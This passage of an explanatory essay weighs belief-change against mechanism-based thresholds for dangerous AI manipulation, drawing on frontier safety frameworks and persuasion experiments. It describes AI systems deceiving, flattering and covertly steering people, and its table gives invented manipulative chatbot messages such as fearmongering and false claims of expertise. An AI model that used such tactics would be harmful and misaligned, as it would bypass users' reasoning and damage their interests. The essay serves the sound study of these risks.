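# Mechanism-based and belief-change definitions of dangerous AI manipulation

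## What a danger threshold for manipulation has to define

An AI system manipulates people when it changes what they believe or do by getting around their reasoning, for example by deceiving them or playing on a fear. Some of the companies that build the most capable models treat manipulation as a possible route to large-scale harm. Google and xAI, the maker of the Grok models, test their models for manipulation as well as for help with weapons and cyber attacks. Before running such a test, a company has to say what result would count as dangerous, and researchers, developers and lawmakers disagree about what that should be.

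### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer says a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company sets each CCL by tracing the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then identifying the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm.

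Google normally assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company, using tests built around particular scenarios of harm. Because a model might reach a CCL before the next round of tests, Google sets an alert threshold just below each one. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google's staff assess how far it still is from the CCL, with outside experts where needed, and draw up a response plan, which usually involves safeguards. If the model is still far short of the CCL and the risk is acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold instead. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), as quoted by the regulatory-analysis site ConductAtlas, reports that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks but not the CCL, and that the company was continuing to deploy safeguards.

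Reaching a CCL for misuse brings heavier duties. Engineers guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who had them could remove the safeguards. Other measures may include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how people use it and checking who they are. The company then writes a safety case, an argument open to scrutiny that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must accept it before release. These duties can make release slower, narrower or more expensive, but they don't permanently ban a model. Developers do hold models back, whether or not a formal threshold is the cause. Google kept its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public for a time over safety concerns, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

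All of this depends on knowing whether a model has reached the level. Some levels have fairly definite criteria. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, describes a level that a model reaches when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Two assessors might disagree about whether a model had reached that level, but they would be applying the same criterion.

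Readers may disagree about what a manipulation threshold covers. When Google added its manipulation level, which it still labels exploratory, Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) described the new category as "persuasiveness", while Google called it "harmful manipulation". Suppose a test finds that a chatbot moves people's views on a tax by ten points on a 100-point scale, using only accurate figures. Someone who thinks the threshold covers persuasiveness may well conclude that the model has crossed it, but someone who thinks it covers manipulation has no reason to.

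Vagueness of this kind lets a developer decide what the threshold means after seeing the results, perhaps when a launch date is close and one reading is much more convenient than the other. Outsiders cannot check the verdict. Nobody can set an alert threshold slightly below a danger threshold whose position is unknown. Google concedes that its assessments will "often involve some level of subjective analysis", and some judgement is surely unavoidable, but judging how close a model has come to a stated level is different from judging what the level was.

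### Persuasion and its neighbours

Much of the confusion comes from words that overlap in ordinary speech. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a large Google DeepMind study, distinguishes six of them. It builds on an earlier framework from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). The distinctions are easiest to see in one example, a shop that wants a customer to buy an extended warranty with a new washing machine.

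*Persuasion* is any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does, whether the means are fair or unfair. Anything the salesman says to sell the warranty is persuasion.

*Rational persuasion* influences a person through relevant facts and reasons that they can weigh. For example, a salesman shows a customer how often a product breaks down and what a typical repair costs, and the customer works out the likely repair bill.

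*Manipulation* bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning. For example, a salesman notices that a customer is anxious and dwells on the danger of a flooded kitchen, which he knows is very rare, until the customer stops comparing prices. Everything he says may be true. Philosophers disagree about exactly where manipulation begins, but most would recognise this as a case of it.

*Deception* means deliberately causing a false belief, and Akbulut and colleagues class it as a special case of manipulation. Here the salesman claims that the manufacturer's guarantee doesn't cover the motor, when he knows it does.

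*Coercion* forcibly narrows someone's choices. For example, the shop refuses to hand over a machine the customer has already paid for unless he also takes the warranty.

*Nudging* changes how the options are laid out without removing any. On the shop's website, the warranty box is already ticked, and the customer can clear it with one click.

### Effect, tactic and harm

Manipulation is usually worse than rational persuasion, but the everyday contrast between them combines several differences. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), a post announcing the DeepMind study, compares two imaginary models. One gives a person facts for a health decision that improves their well-being. The other uses fear to pressure them into a decision that damages their health. The two cases differ in both means and result, and mixed cases are harder to classify. A model might frighten a smoker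 into quitting, or give a patient accurate facts that lead, by bad luck, to a treatment that goes wrong. King's comparison also leaves out how many people each model sways, which could be most of those who talk to it or hardly any.

A threshold can rest on the size of the effect, the tactic or the harm, and each requires different evidence. The size of the effect is how far people's beliefs or behaviour move, and measuring it takes an experiment with human participants. Tactics show up in what the model writes, so an assessor can look for them in transcripts even if the model convinced nobody. Harm is the resulting damage, such as lost savings or a damaged election. Much of it becomes visible only after release, and researchers cannot ethically cause it on purpose. Akbulut and colleagues therefore used small stand-ins, such as whether participants would donate part of a bonus of about three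 dollars to a campaign group that, unknown to them, did not exist.

A threshold also has to distinguish *process harm*, the wrong done to a person's reasoning by manipulating them, from *outcome harm*, the damage that follows if the manipulation succeeds. The anxious customer who hears about flooded kitchens but leaves without a warranty has suffered only process harm. If he buys a warranty he does not need, he has suffered both. On this account, all manipulation involves process harm, whether or not it succeeds, but outcome harm also requires the person's belief or behaviour to change in a way that works against their interests. Neither term covers a loss that follows honest advice, and Akbulut and colleagues explicitly set aside the question of when rational persuasion does harm.

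### Capability, propensity and efficacy

A model can be good at manipulation but seldom use it. *Capability* is what a model can do when someone makes a serious effort to draw it out. *Propensity* is how often the model uses manipulative tactics under given instructions. *Efficacy* is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change after they interact with the model, compared with a control group. Developers already organise some of their testing along these lines. In its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI assesses safety-relevant behaviours separately from "dual-use capabilities" and puts harmful manipulation among the capabilities.

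To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues counted *manipulative cues*, meaning identifiable tactics in a model's messages. A second language model read the conversations and marked each instance of eight cues, including false urgency and appeals to guilt. Their main figure is the share of the model's responses that contain at least one cue, measured under two sets of instructions. Both sets gave the model a hidden goal. The first also told it to use particular cues in pursuing that goal, while the second did not tell it to manipulate and told it not to deceive the participant or make up misinformation. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of responses contained a cue under the first set and 8.8% under the second. A propensity figure therefore means little without the instructions the model was given.

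Capability is harder to measure, because any one experiment tries only some of the ways of using a model. If a chatbot fails to move opinion under one prompt, a more skilful campaigner with a better prompt might still succeed, so an experiment gives only a lower bound on capability. Google says its tests need to be conservative because outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google's own testers do.

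Measuring efficacy also doesn't show whether a model changed people's opinions with good evidence or by scaring them. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy, although they set out to study manipulation.

### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, participants first answer an opinion question, such as whether they support a farm subsidy reform, on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them to groups. One group discusses the question with a model instructed to argue for one side, while a control group does something else. Afterwards, everyone answers the same question again.

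The control group matters because people change their answers for many reasons, including having had a few minutes to think. In the DeepMind study of 10,101 participants, the control group turned over cards with short written arguments. The cards leaned towards one side, as the model did, so the study compared a slanted conversation with slanted reading material.

The simplest way to report the result is the average difference in points. If the chat group moves from 45 to 57 on average and the card group from 45 to 50, the conversation moved people 7 points more than the cards did. Researchers can also count the people who changed position. Akbulut and colleagues do this for participants who started on the side opposed to the model, recording a "flip" when someone crosses the midpoint of 50. Counting flips is easy to explain but ignores how far each person moved. A move from 49 to 51 counts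 as a flip, but a move from 5 to 45, which is twenty times as large, does not.

Suppose that 40 of 100 people change position after a chat and 25 of 100 do so after reading cards. The gap is 15 percentage points. Many studies report an *odds ratio* instead, which is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another. Odds compare the people who changed with the people who did not, so they are 40 to 60 in the chat group and 25 to 75 in the card group:

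(40/60) / (25/75) = 2

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups, and a ratio of 2 means that the odds doubled. In this example, 1.6 times as many people changed their minds, not twice as many. The same ratio can also come from gaps of different sizes. If 2 of 100 people changed position after the chat and 1 of 100 after the cards, the odds ratio would again be about 2, but the gap would be only one percentage point. A threshold defined only by an odds ratio would treat those two results as equal.

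The choice of control group can matter as much as the model's behavior. In the invented figures below, the model always changes the position of 40 people in 100, and only the control group varies.

| What the control group does | Changed position in the control group | Gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads nothing | 10 of 100 | 30 points | 6 |
| Reads argument cards | 25 of 100 | 15 points | 2 |
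| Talks to a skilled human campaigner | 40 of 100 | 0 points | 1 |

The model looks formidable when compared with the weakest control but appears to add nothing when compared with the strongest. All three comparisons are legitimate, but they answer different questions, so a threshold's definition has to state which one applies. Google's misuse thresholds use a baseline "without generative AI", which rules out another chatbot as the comparison but could equally mean a blank page, a leaflet or a human campaigner.

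The same problem arises with real data. The DeepMind study found the model least effective on health, where people were choosing between two fictitious supplements. The control cards were also unusually persuasive on that topic. The researchers presented them as focus-group reviews, whereas the policy cards purported to summarise search results and the finance cards gave analysts' views. Akbulut and colleagues think the stronger control may account for part of the low health result. They also suggest that the model's built-in caution about medical topics made it a duller conversational partner, and participants did rate it as more repetitive on health than on the other topics. Both explanations could be right, and the odds ratio alone cannot distinguish a weak model from persuasive control cards.

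The dispute is over what should make a model count as dangerous. Under a *belief-change definition*, a model is dangerous if it shifts beliefs or behaviour by more than a set amount, whatever the means. Under a *mechanism-based definition*, it is dangerous if it uses or can use deceptive or exploitative tactics. A *two-part definition* requires both a manipulative tactic and a harmful effect.

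## The case for measuring how far a model shifts beliefs

People who favour a belief-change definition start from the damage they want to prevent. A chatbot that wins over many voters with accurate but one-sided facts might swing an election, while one that lies in every message but convinces nobody will not. Suppose a million people vote, and one candidate leads by 505,000 to 495,000. The rival needs just over 5,000 of the leader's supporters to switch. Whether or not the chatbot is honest, it has to talk to about 500,000 supporters, nearly all of them, if it converts one in 100, but only about 50,000 if it converts one in ten.

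Researchers can also measure an effect without judging intent. An assessor who calls a message deceptive has to decide that the model deliberately caused a false belief, and it is far from clear what "deliberately" means for a language model. An assessor who calls an appeal to fear exploitative has to decide how much fear the facts warrant. An experiment with a control group requires neither judgement, so two teams with opposite politics should get roughly the same result from the same design.

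A list of forbidden tactics also misses any tactic its writers didn't think of. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders and looked for the source of the models' advantage. Across 13 test conditions, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of *accurate* claims accounted for only 75%, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were accurate. An assessor searching transcripts for guilt trips or false urgency could easily pass a model that persuades people by making a large number of plausible claims. The finding is mostly a correlation, so the claims may not have caused the persuasion. That matters little to the case for measuring belief change, because the before-and-after measurement detected the shift whatever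 its cause.

### OpenAI's persuasion category, 2023 to 2025

The clearest example of a belief-change threshold is no longer in use. In December 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began tracking persuasion as one of four categories of catastrophic risk, alongside cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated a model by the most persuasive human content it could match. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, whereas a model could produce anything up to its own level at almost no cost.

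| Level | What the model can produce | Why OpenAI drew a line there |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Content about as persuasive as a low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little impact |
| Medium | Content that matches "typical human-written content", such as a reputable op-ed or a chat with a randomly chosen person | Similar to hiring "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce" for politics, marketing or scams |
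| High | Content as effective as "a country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Content that can "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief "that goes against their natural interest" | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI committed to releasing only models that rated medium or lower after safeguards, and to developing further only those that rated high or lower. The wording of the levels doesn't mention deceit or exploitation, although OpenAI put its tests of deception and social engineering in this category. A model could therefore have reached "high" by honest argument alone. The critical level is a partial exception because it refers to people's interests, which comes close to referring to harm.

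OpenAI called the levels speculative and illustrated them with possible tests. Staff might compare political articles written by a model with ones written by people, or see whether a digital "friend" could shift someone's politics over a long series of conversations. OpenAI later published results from quicker tests. One used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Human raters scored the persuasiveness of replies from the forum and from a model. OpenAI's December 2024 system card for its o1 model placed that model and its recent predecessors between the 80th and 90th percentiles of human writers, below the 95th percentile that the company would have considered clearly superhuman.

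Two other tests were games between models. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to get a payment out of another. In MakeMeSay, one model tries to get another to say a secret codeword. OpenAI reported in early 2025 that GPT-4.5 got a payment in a little over half of its conversations and got the other model to say the codeword in roughly seven out of ten.

None of these tests measured a change in a person's beliefs. The ChangeMyView raters judged how persuasive an argument looked, not whether it persuaded them, and the target in the games was software. OpenAI had adopted a belief-change definition but relied on proxies, which counts somewhat against the claim that effects are easy to measure. A proper experiment needs hundreds or thousands of people, and OpenAI wanted automated tests that could keep pace with its increasingly frequent model releases.

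OpenAI's recent models had reached the medium level for persuasion by the spring of 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). On April 15 the company dropped the persuasion category. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves close tracking for risks that meet five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the ability to the harm, and tests that track it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must also be something nobody could already cause without frontier AI, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

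OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but it did not say which criteria they failed. Severity and novelty seem the most likely, since a stolen election may be a disaster without causing deaths or measurable financial loss, and propaganda long predates AI. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, presented the change as OpenAI no longer seeing mass manipulation as a critical risk. This is slightly stronger than OpenAI's own explanation, which also described many of the problems as ones for society as a whole to solve.

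Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI handles persuasion through other parts of its safety work. The Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. OpenAI's usage policies forbid political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigators look for covert influence operations and shut them down. The company also said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are. But these are mostly rules about conduct, and none sets a level of persuasive effect at which OpenAI would have to hold a model back.

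Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measured belief change directly in a study published in April 2024. Its researchers asked people how far they agreed with a claim, showed them a short argument written by a person or a model, and asked again. Newer models were more persuasive than older ones, and the arguments of Claude 3 Opus, its strongest model at the time, showed no statistically significant difference in persuasiveness from the human ones. Readers saw a single written argument and could not reply, so the study did not test how persuasive a model could be in conversation.

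### How persuasive models are now

Hackenburg's team, based mainly at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, answered that question with 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. Participants typically spent about 14 minutes exchanging text messages with a person or an AI model that was trying to change their view of a British policy proposal. Nobody told them which it was. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

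The researchers sought out strong human opponents. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, and the researchers paid each of them to prepare for about eight hours and offered cash prizes for the best results. The canvassers came from a professional fundraising firm. This table gives the results in points on a 100-point scale of agreement.

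| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI models therefore moved people by about 13 points. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters a further eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. The AI normally answered in under a second with nearly 300 words. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' pace of about 50 words every minute and a half, it did no better than the coached debaters.

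Other experiments found similar effects. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes a study of American voters in which about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of traditional political advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

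### Covert and open persuasion

In all of this work, participants had agreed to a conversation in which the other side openly argued a case. Many people are more frightened by the idea that an assistant they use every day might quietly tilt its answers. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this scenario in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

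Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a standard deviation being a measure of how widely people's answers spread. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. (The 21 cannot be set against the 13 points in the debaters' experiment, because one counts people and the other counts points on a scale.)

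This result is very useful to defenders of the belief-change definition. The covert chatbot is close to a textbook case of hidden influence, and anyone judging by its methods would have rated it the more dangerous of the two, but it barely changed people's beliefs.

This difference does not show that concealment weakens persuasion, because the two groups also received different amounts of argument. An openly persuasive conversation is about the policy throughout, while the covert chatbot had to wait for its user to raise economic policy, which most people rarely do. To isolate concealment, researchers have to keep the conversation the same and vary only what people know about it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, did roughly this with 60 British policy issues. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect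 on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more, whereas labelling it as an AI made little difference. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, a similar warning had no detectable effect. Concealment seems to help a persuader in some settings, but much less than getting people to engage with the argument at length.

Covert influence can also be strong when the subject is bound to come up. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot, without telling them that a fifth of the books were sponsored. The chatbot's persuasion nearly tripled how often people chose a sponsored book. The chatbot users had come for a recommendation and probably had no settled view to defend.

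The danger also depends on how many people each method reaches. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. But a company that covertly altered its chatbot would not need anyone's agreement and could reach every user at once. On the yes-or-no measure, a 1-point shift among all users changes as many opinions as a 21-point shift among about one user in 21. If fewer people than that would sit through an open attempt, the covert method would change more opinions. The experiment makes it seem far-fetched that a chatbot could secretly remake its users' politics, at least over eight weeks, but it doesn't show that covert influence is always the smaller danger.

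### Where to draw the line

A belief-change definition needs a threshold, but persuasive effects increase smoothly from zero, with no obvious point at which a model becomes dangerous. The natural solution is to base the threshold on human persuasion. Chen, Kalla and Le found that seven models already exceeded the persuasive effect of a campaign advertisement, and the models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, which were already on the market, exceeded that of an expert human in a text conversation. A threshold at either level would have required safeguards long ago.

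OpenAI avoided this problem by setting its "high" level far above ordinary persuaders, but nobody can use that level as a measure. It is hard to say how many points a "country-wide change agent" would move a stranger's beliefs in 14 minutes, and much of what makes such a person effective, such as fame, allies and years of repetition, would be absent from a chat. When the framework first appeared, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed it in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* but complained that it was very vague in places and that its critical thresholds in general seemed too high.

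Even an agreed threshold would not settle whether a given model had passed it. The AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the ten policies in the British experiments. The same models beat the coached debaters at full speed but only tied with them when slowed down. A developer could put its model above or below the threshold by choosing the topic or the length of the messages, much as it could by choosing a weak or a strong control group. Shifts towards the truth also count the same as shifts away from it, so a model that talks people out of conspiracy theories could pass the threshold too.

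Defenders can reply that most safety limits are somewhat arbitrary. The legal alcohol limit isn't the exact point at which a driver becomes dangerous, but a fixed limit is still better than leaving each police officer to decide. A developer could publish the topics, the control group and the human comparison in advance, and test the model at full speed because a malicious user would run it that way. Crossing the limit could trigger a closer look rather than a ban.

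This answers most of the complaint that the cut-off is arbitrary. The harder problem is that alcohol limits rest on evidence of how crash risk rises with blood alcohol, and no comparable evidence links points on an opinion scale to damaged elections or lost savings. Until researchers have such evidence, a cut-off of 10 points is as defensible as one of 5 or 20.

### From a shifted answer to a changed vote

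One of the gaps in our knowledge is how long the shifts last. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 of their participants rate the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A threshold based on answers given minutes after a conversation would therefore be applied to an AI effect about seven times as large as the one that remained months later.

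Defenders have two fair answers to this. A campaign needs its effect to last only until polling day, so a conversation in the final week might be enough. And a 14-minute chat still had a detectable effect most of a year later, which is in some ways more surprising than the decay and hard to explain as participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear. Whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect is an open question. Eight weeks of occasional covert argument had little cumulative effect, but nobody has run the same test with open persuasion.

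Hackenburg and colleagues also tested behaviour separately, because earlier research by some of the team had found that an AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that the fact-heavy conversations that shift opinions most are less effective at getting people to act. Participants talked with either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. They then received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

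This is good evidence that AI persuasion can change behaviour as well as opinions. It doesn't show that an opinion score predicts behaviour, because the researchers used a different strategy for the donations, instructing the model to explain what each gift would achieve. When they offered participants a new £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers. The stakes were also tiny, and someone who gives away 20 pence of a windfall may be much harder to persuade about a vote or a pension. A belief-change definition can account for these limits, since it covers behaviour as well as belief, but only if developers measure the behaviour they are worried about instead of inferring it from a survey answer.

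The largest gap between experiments and real use may arise before the conversation starts. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps, first receiving a message and then accepting it. Experiments with paid participants nearly guarantee the first step. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that this step usually fails outside the laboratory. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, one campaign that used chatbots to text voters got a reply from only 1.7% of them. Republican groups paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet the polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

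The polling comparison is weak evidence, since polls can be wrong for many reasons and advertisements differ from conversations. The reply rate is stronger evidence, although it comes from a single campaign. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise accepts that models are persuasive but thinks turning that persuasiveness into real influence may be harder.

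Defenders can answer that a developer can test the effect of a conversation before release but cannot fully know the model's reach, which depends on who deploys it and where. The same model could power a campaign that sends unsolicited texts and struggles to get replies, or a companion app whose users already talk to it for an hour a day.

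## The case for looking at the tactics a model uses

Mechanism-based definitions have practical appeal in large part because a developer can apply them before release, by reading what its model writes. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, sets out the position in detail.

AI companies' existing rules mainly target bad outcomes, such as a user harming themselves. These rules work well when the outcome is plainly bad, but whether an outcome is bad often depends on the person. A chatbot that persuades people to count calories may help one user reach a healthy weight and endanger another who is already too thin, and the company seldom knows which of them is typing. Lying to either user is wrong, so the company can prohibit it without knowing which one the chatbot is talking to.

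El-Sayed and colleagues also expect people to agree about tactics more readily than about outcomes. People who disagree about whether a vote was a mistake can still agree that nobody should have tricked the voter. Tactics are also easier to trace, because a false claim appears in the transcript, while a user's lost savings may be due to the chatbot, a friend's tip or bad luck. The problem is more urgent in conversation because a model can adjust its approach with every reply, over weeks, in steps too small to notice, and no human reviews most of what it writes.

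The most ambitious argument for looking at tactics is that someone whose reasoning a model has impaired is more likely to choose badly, so stopping one tactic could prevent many kinds of damage. This is plausible, but it rests on the concept of manipulation rather than on measurements of how often manipulated people choose worse.

### Six mechanisms

On their definition, a model's output is manipulative if it is likely to change what users believe, prefer or do, works by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade users' decision-making. The definition doesn't require that anyone is actually convinced or that there was any intent.

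El-Sayed and colleagues make this usable by listing six mechanisms of persuasion and the model features that contribute to each. The table applies them to a banking chatbot whose owner has told it to move customers' savings into a risky fund. The messages are made up, and the last column gives the paper's ranking of how likely each mechanism is to cause process harm.

| Mechanism | Contributing features of the model | Example message | Risk |
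|---|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Believable falsehoods, fake expertise, posing as a human | "In my 20 years as an adviser, this fund has never lost money." | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Guilt, fearmongering, social pressure, threats, gaslighting (making people doubt their sense of reality) | "Leave your money where it is and your children will pay for it." | Higher |
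| Anthropomorphism | A human name, saying "I", simulated feelings | "I'd be heartbroken to see you miss this." | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Flattery, mimicry, agreeing with whatever the user thinks | "You understand markets better than most people I talk to." | Intermediate |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Defaults, decoys, selective facts, a high opening figure | "You could put in £20,000. Or start small, with £5,000." | Intermediate |
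| Personalisation | Remembering the user, adapting to views, personality and mood | "You hope to retire at 60, so let's see what it might be worth by then." | Lower |

Personalisation ranks lowest because fitting an argument to the listener can be part of reasoning with them honestly. Personalisation can still make other mechanisms more effective, for instance by helping a model identify customers anxious enough for fearmongering to work. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the ranking is "not an exact science" and use it only to decide which safeguards to build first.

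Much of the evidence behind the list comes from research on human persuaders, robots and older computer programs, so the case that each feature makes a language model more persuasive is partly indirect. Most of the features are also harmless in ordinary use. Nearly every chatbot says "I" and is polite, so a threshold that treated all six mechanisms as warning signs would flag almost all of them. Only deception and the manipulative strategies come close to being wrong in themselves.

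Developers can build safeguards directly from the list. Testers can try to provoke a particular tactic, such as gaslighting, and record which attempts succeed. Engineers can train a classifier, a model that labels text, to recognise the tactic. Jigsaw, a Google unit, had already built classifiers for fearmongering, scapegoating and setting "us" against "them". A company can use the classifier to filter a chatbot's messages, or to penalise the chatbot for manipulative ones during training. It can also instruct the chatbot to write like a neutral reporter, which is easy but unreliable.

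Many companies already train models on human ratings, but raters may not notice that a message is manipulating them, and they may prefer flattery. Training would then reward the behaviour it should remove. AI assistants might help by pointing out manipulative passages to raters. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, might also help, because it doesn't rely on a human spotting the manipulation in the text.

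To avoid relying on transcripts alone, El-Sayed and colleagues were also preparing experiments in which a model would try to persuade people to do something harmless, such as downloading a fake virus.

### What makes a tactic manipulative

Lists of manipulative tactics tend to look alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists charming someone, exaggerating the advantages of a choice and making them feel guilty for preferring another. Identifying what these tactics have in common is harder than listing them, but until we do, we can't tell whether a new tactic belongs on the list.

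One answer is that manipulative tactics are hidden. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on a person's decisions, usually through some weakness in how people decide. It compares two groups of friends. One group openly tempts someone who shouldn't drink with fine martinis. The other wants her to stay sober and quietly posts articles about alcohol and weight gain where she will see them. The paper argues that only the second group manipulates her, although its aim is kinder, because she can't take its plan into account the way she can an open temptation. Researchers still use this account. For example, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards a hidden objective.

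The philosopher Robert Noggle looks at the state of mind that the manipulator produces. As Susser and colleagues summarise his theory, beliefs should be true, desires should aim at things we have reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. Manipulators make a person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these standards. Akbulut and colleagues draw on Noggle's more recent work in their definition and use his phrase "faulty mental state" for what manipulation produces.

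Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulators choose a way to get someone to do something without caring whether it will show that person any reasons for doing it. A car salesman who sincerely believes that a car suits his customer still manipulates her if he picks his pitch only because it sells.

In 2016, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defined an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. Susser and colleagues object, correctly, that "sufficiently" relies on an unstated value judgement. But Sunstein's definition allows for degrees of manipulation, which a threshold probably requires.

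### Intent without a mind

Most of these theories describe people, who have aims and can hide them. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask how far the theories apply to machines. They examine four possible elements of a definition: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would improve its score in training. A chatbot trained on users' approval has an incentive to flatter users, though it may never learn to do so. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of the influence. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, but they see no general answer to what people must be unaware of. It could be the model's aim, its training, or the fact that they are talking to a machine. Including harm in the definition means deciding which changes in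 a person are bad, and for political opinions that decision is itself political.

Intent is the most awkward of the four. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. The system doesn't have to be conscious to meet this definition, which is meant to distinguish a chance remark from a systematic pattern. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) recommends the same test to lawmakers.

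Applying it to a language model is difficult. One approach, borrowed from criminal law, is to check whether the system had alternatives, foresaw the result and benefited from it. That requires knowing what the model predicts and prefers, which engineers cannot simply read off its internal numbers. A more practical approach is to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour adapts. Suppose the banking chatbot mentions children only to parents, flatters only customers who boast, and does neither once its owner tells it just to answer questions. That pattern would be hard to dismiss as a quirk of style.

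The goal in this example is the bank's, so the test does not show that the model has goals of its own. This hardly matters for a threshold about misuse, which concerns what a malicious owner could get the model to do. It matters more if the concern is that a model will manipulate people without being asked.

A definition can also leave intent out, as El-Sayed and colleagues do. Carroll and colleagues warn that this may catch accidental behaviour, although a developer looking for danger might accept some false alarms. Klenk's theory is based on indifference, which is easier to attribute to a model than a plan. But if engineers train a model only on whether people end up agreeing with it, nothing in its training favours messages that show people good reasons. By Klenk's standard, almost everything the model writes might then count as manipulative, even a sound argument that it uses because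 sound arguments happen to work, and nobody could tell this from a transcript.

### Four hard cases

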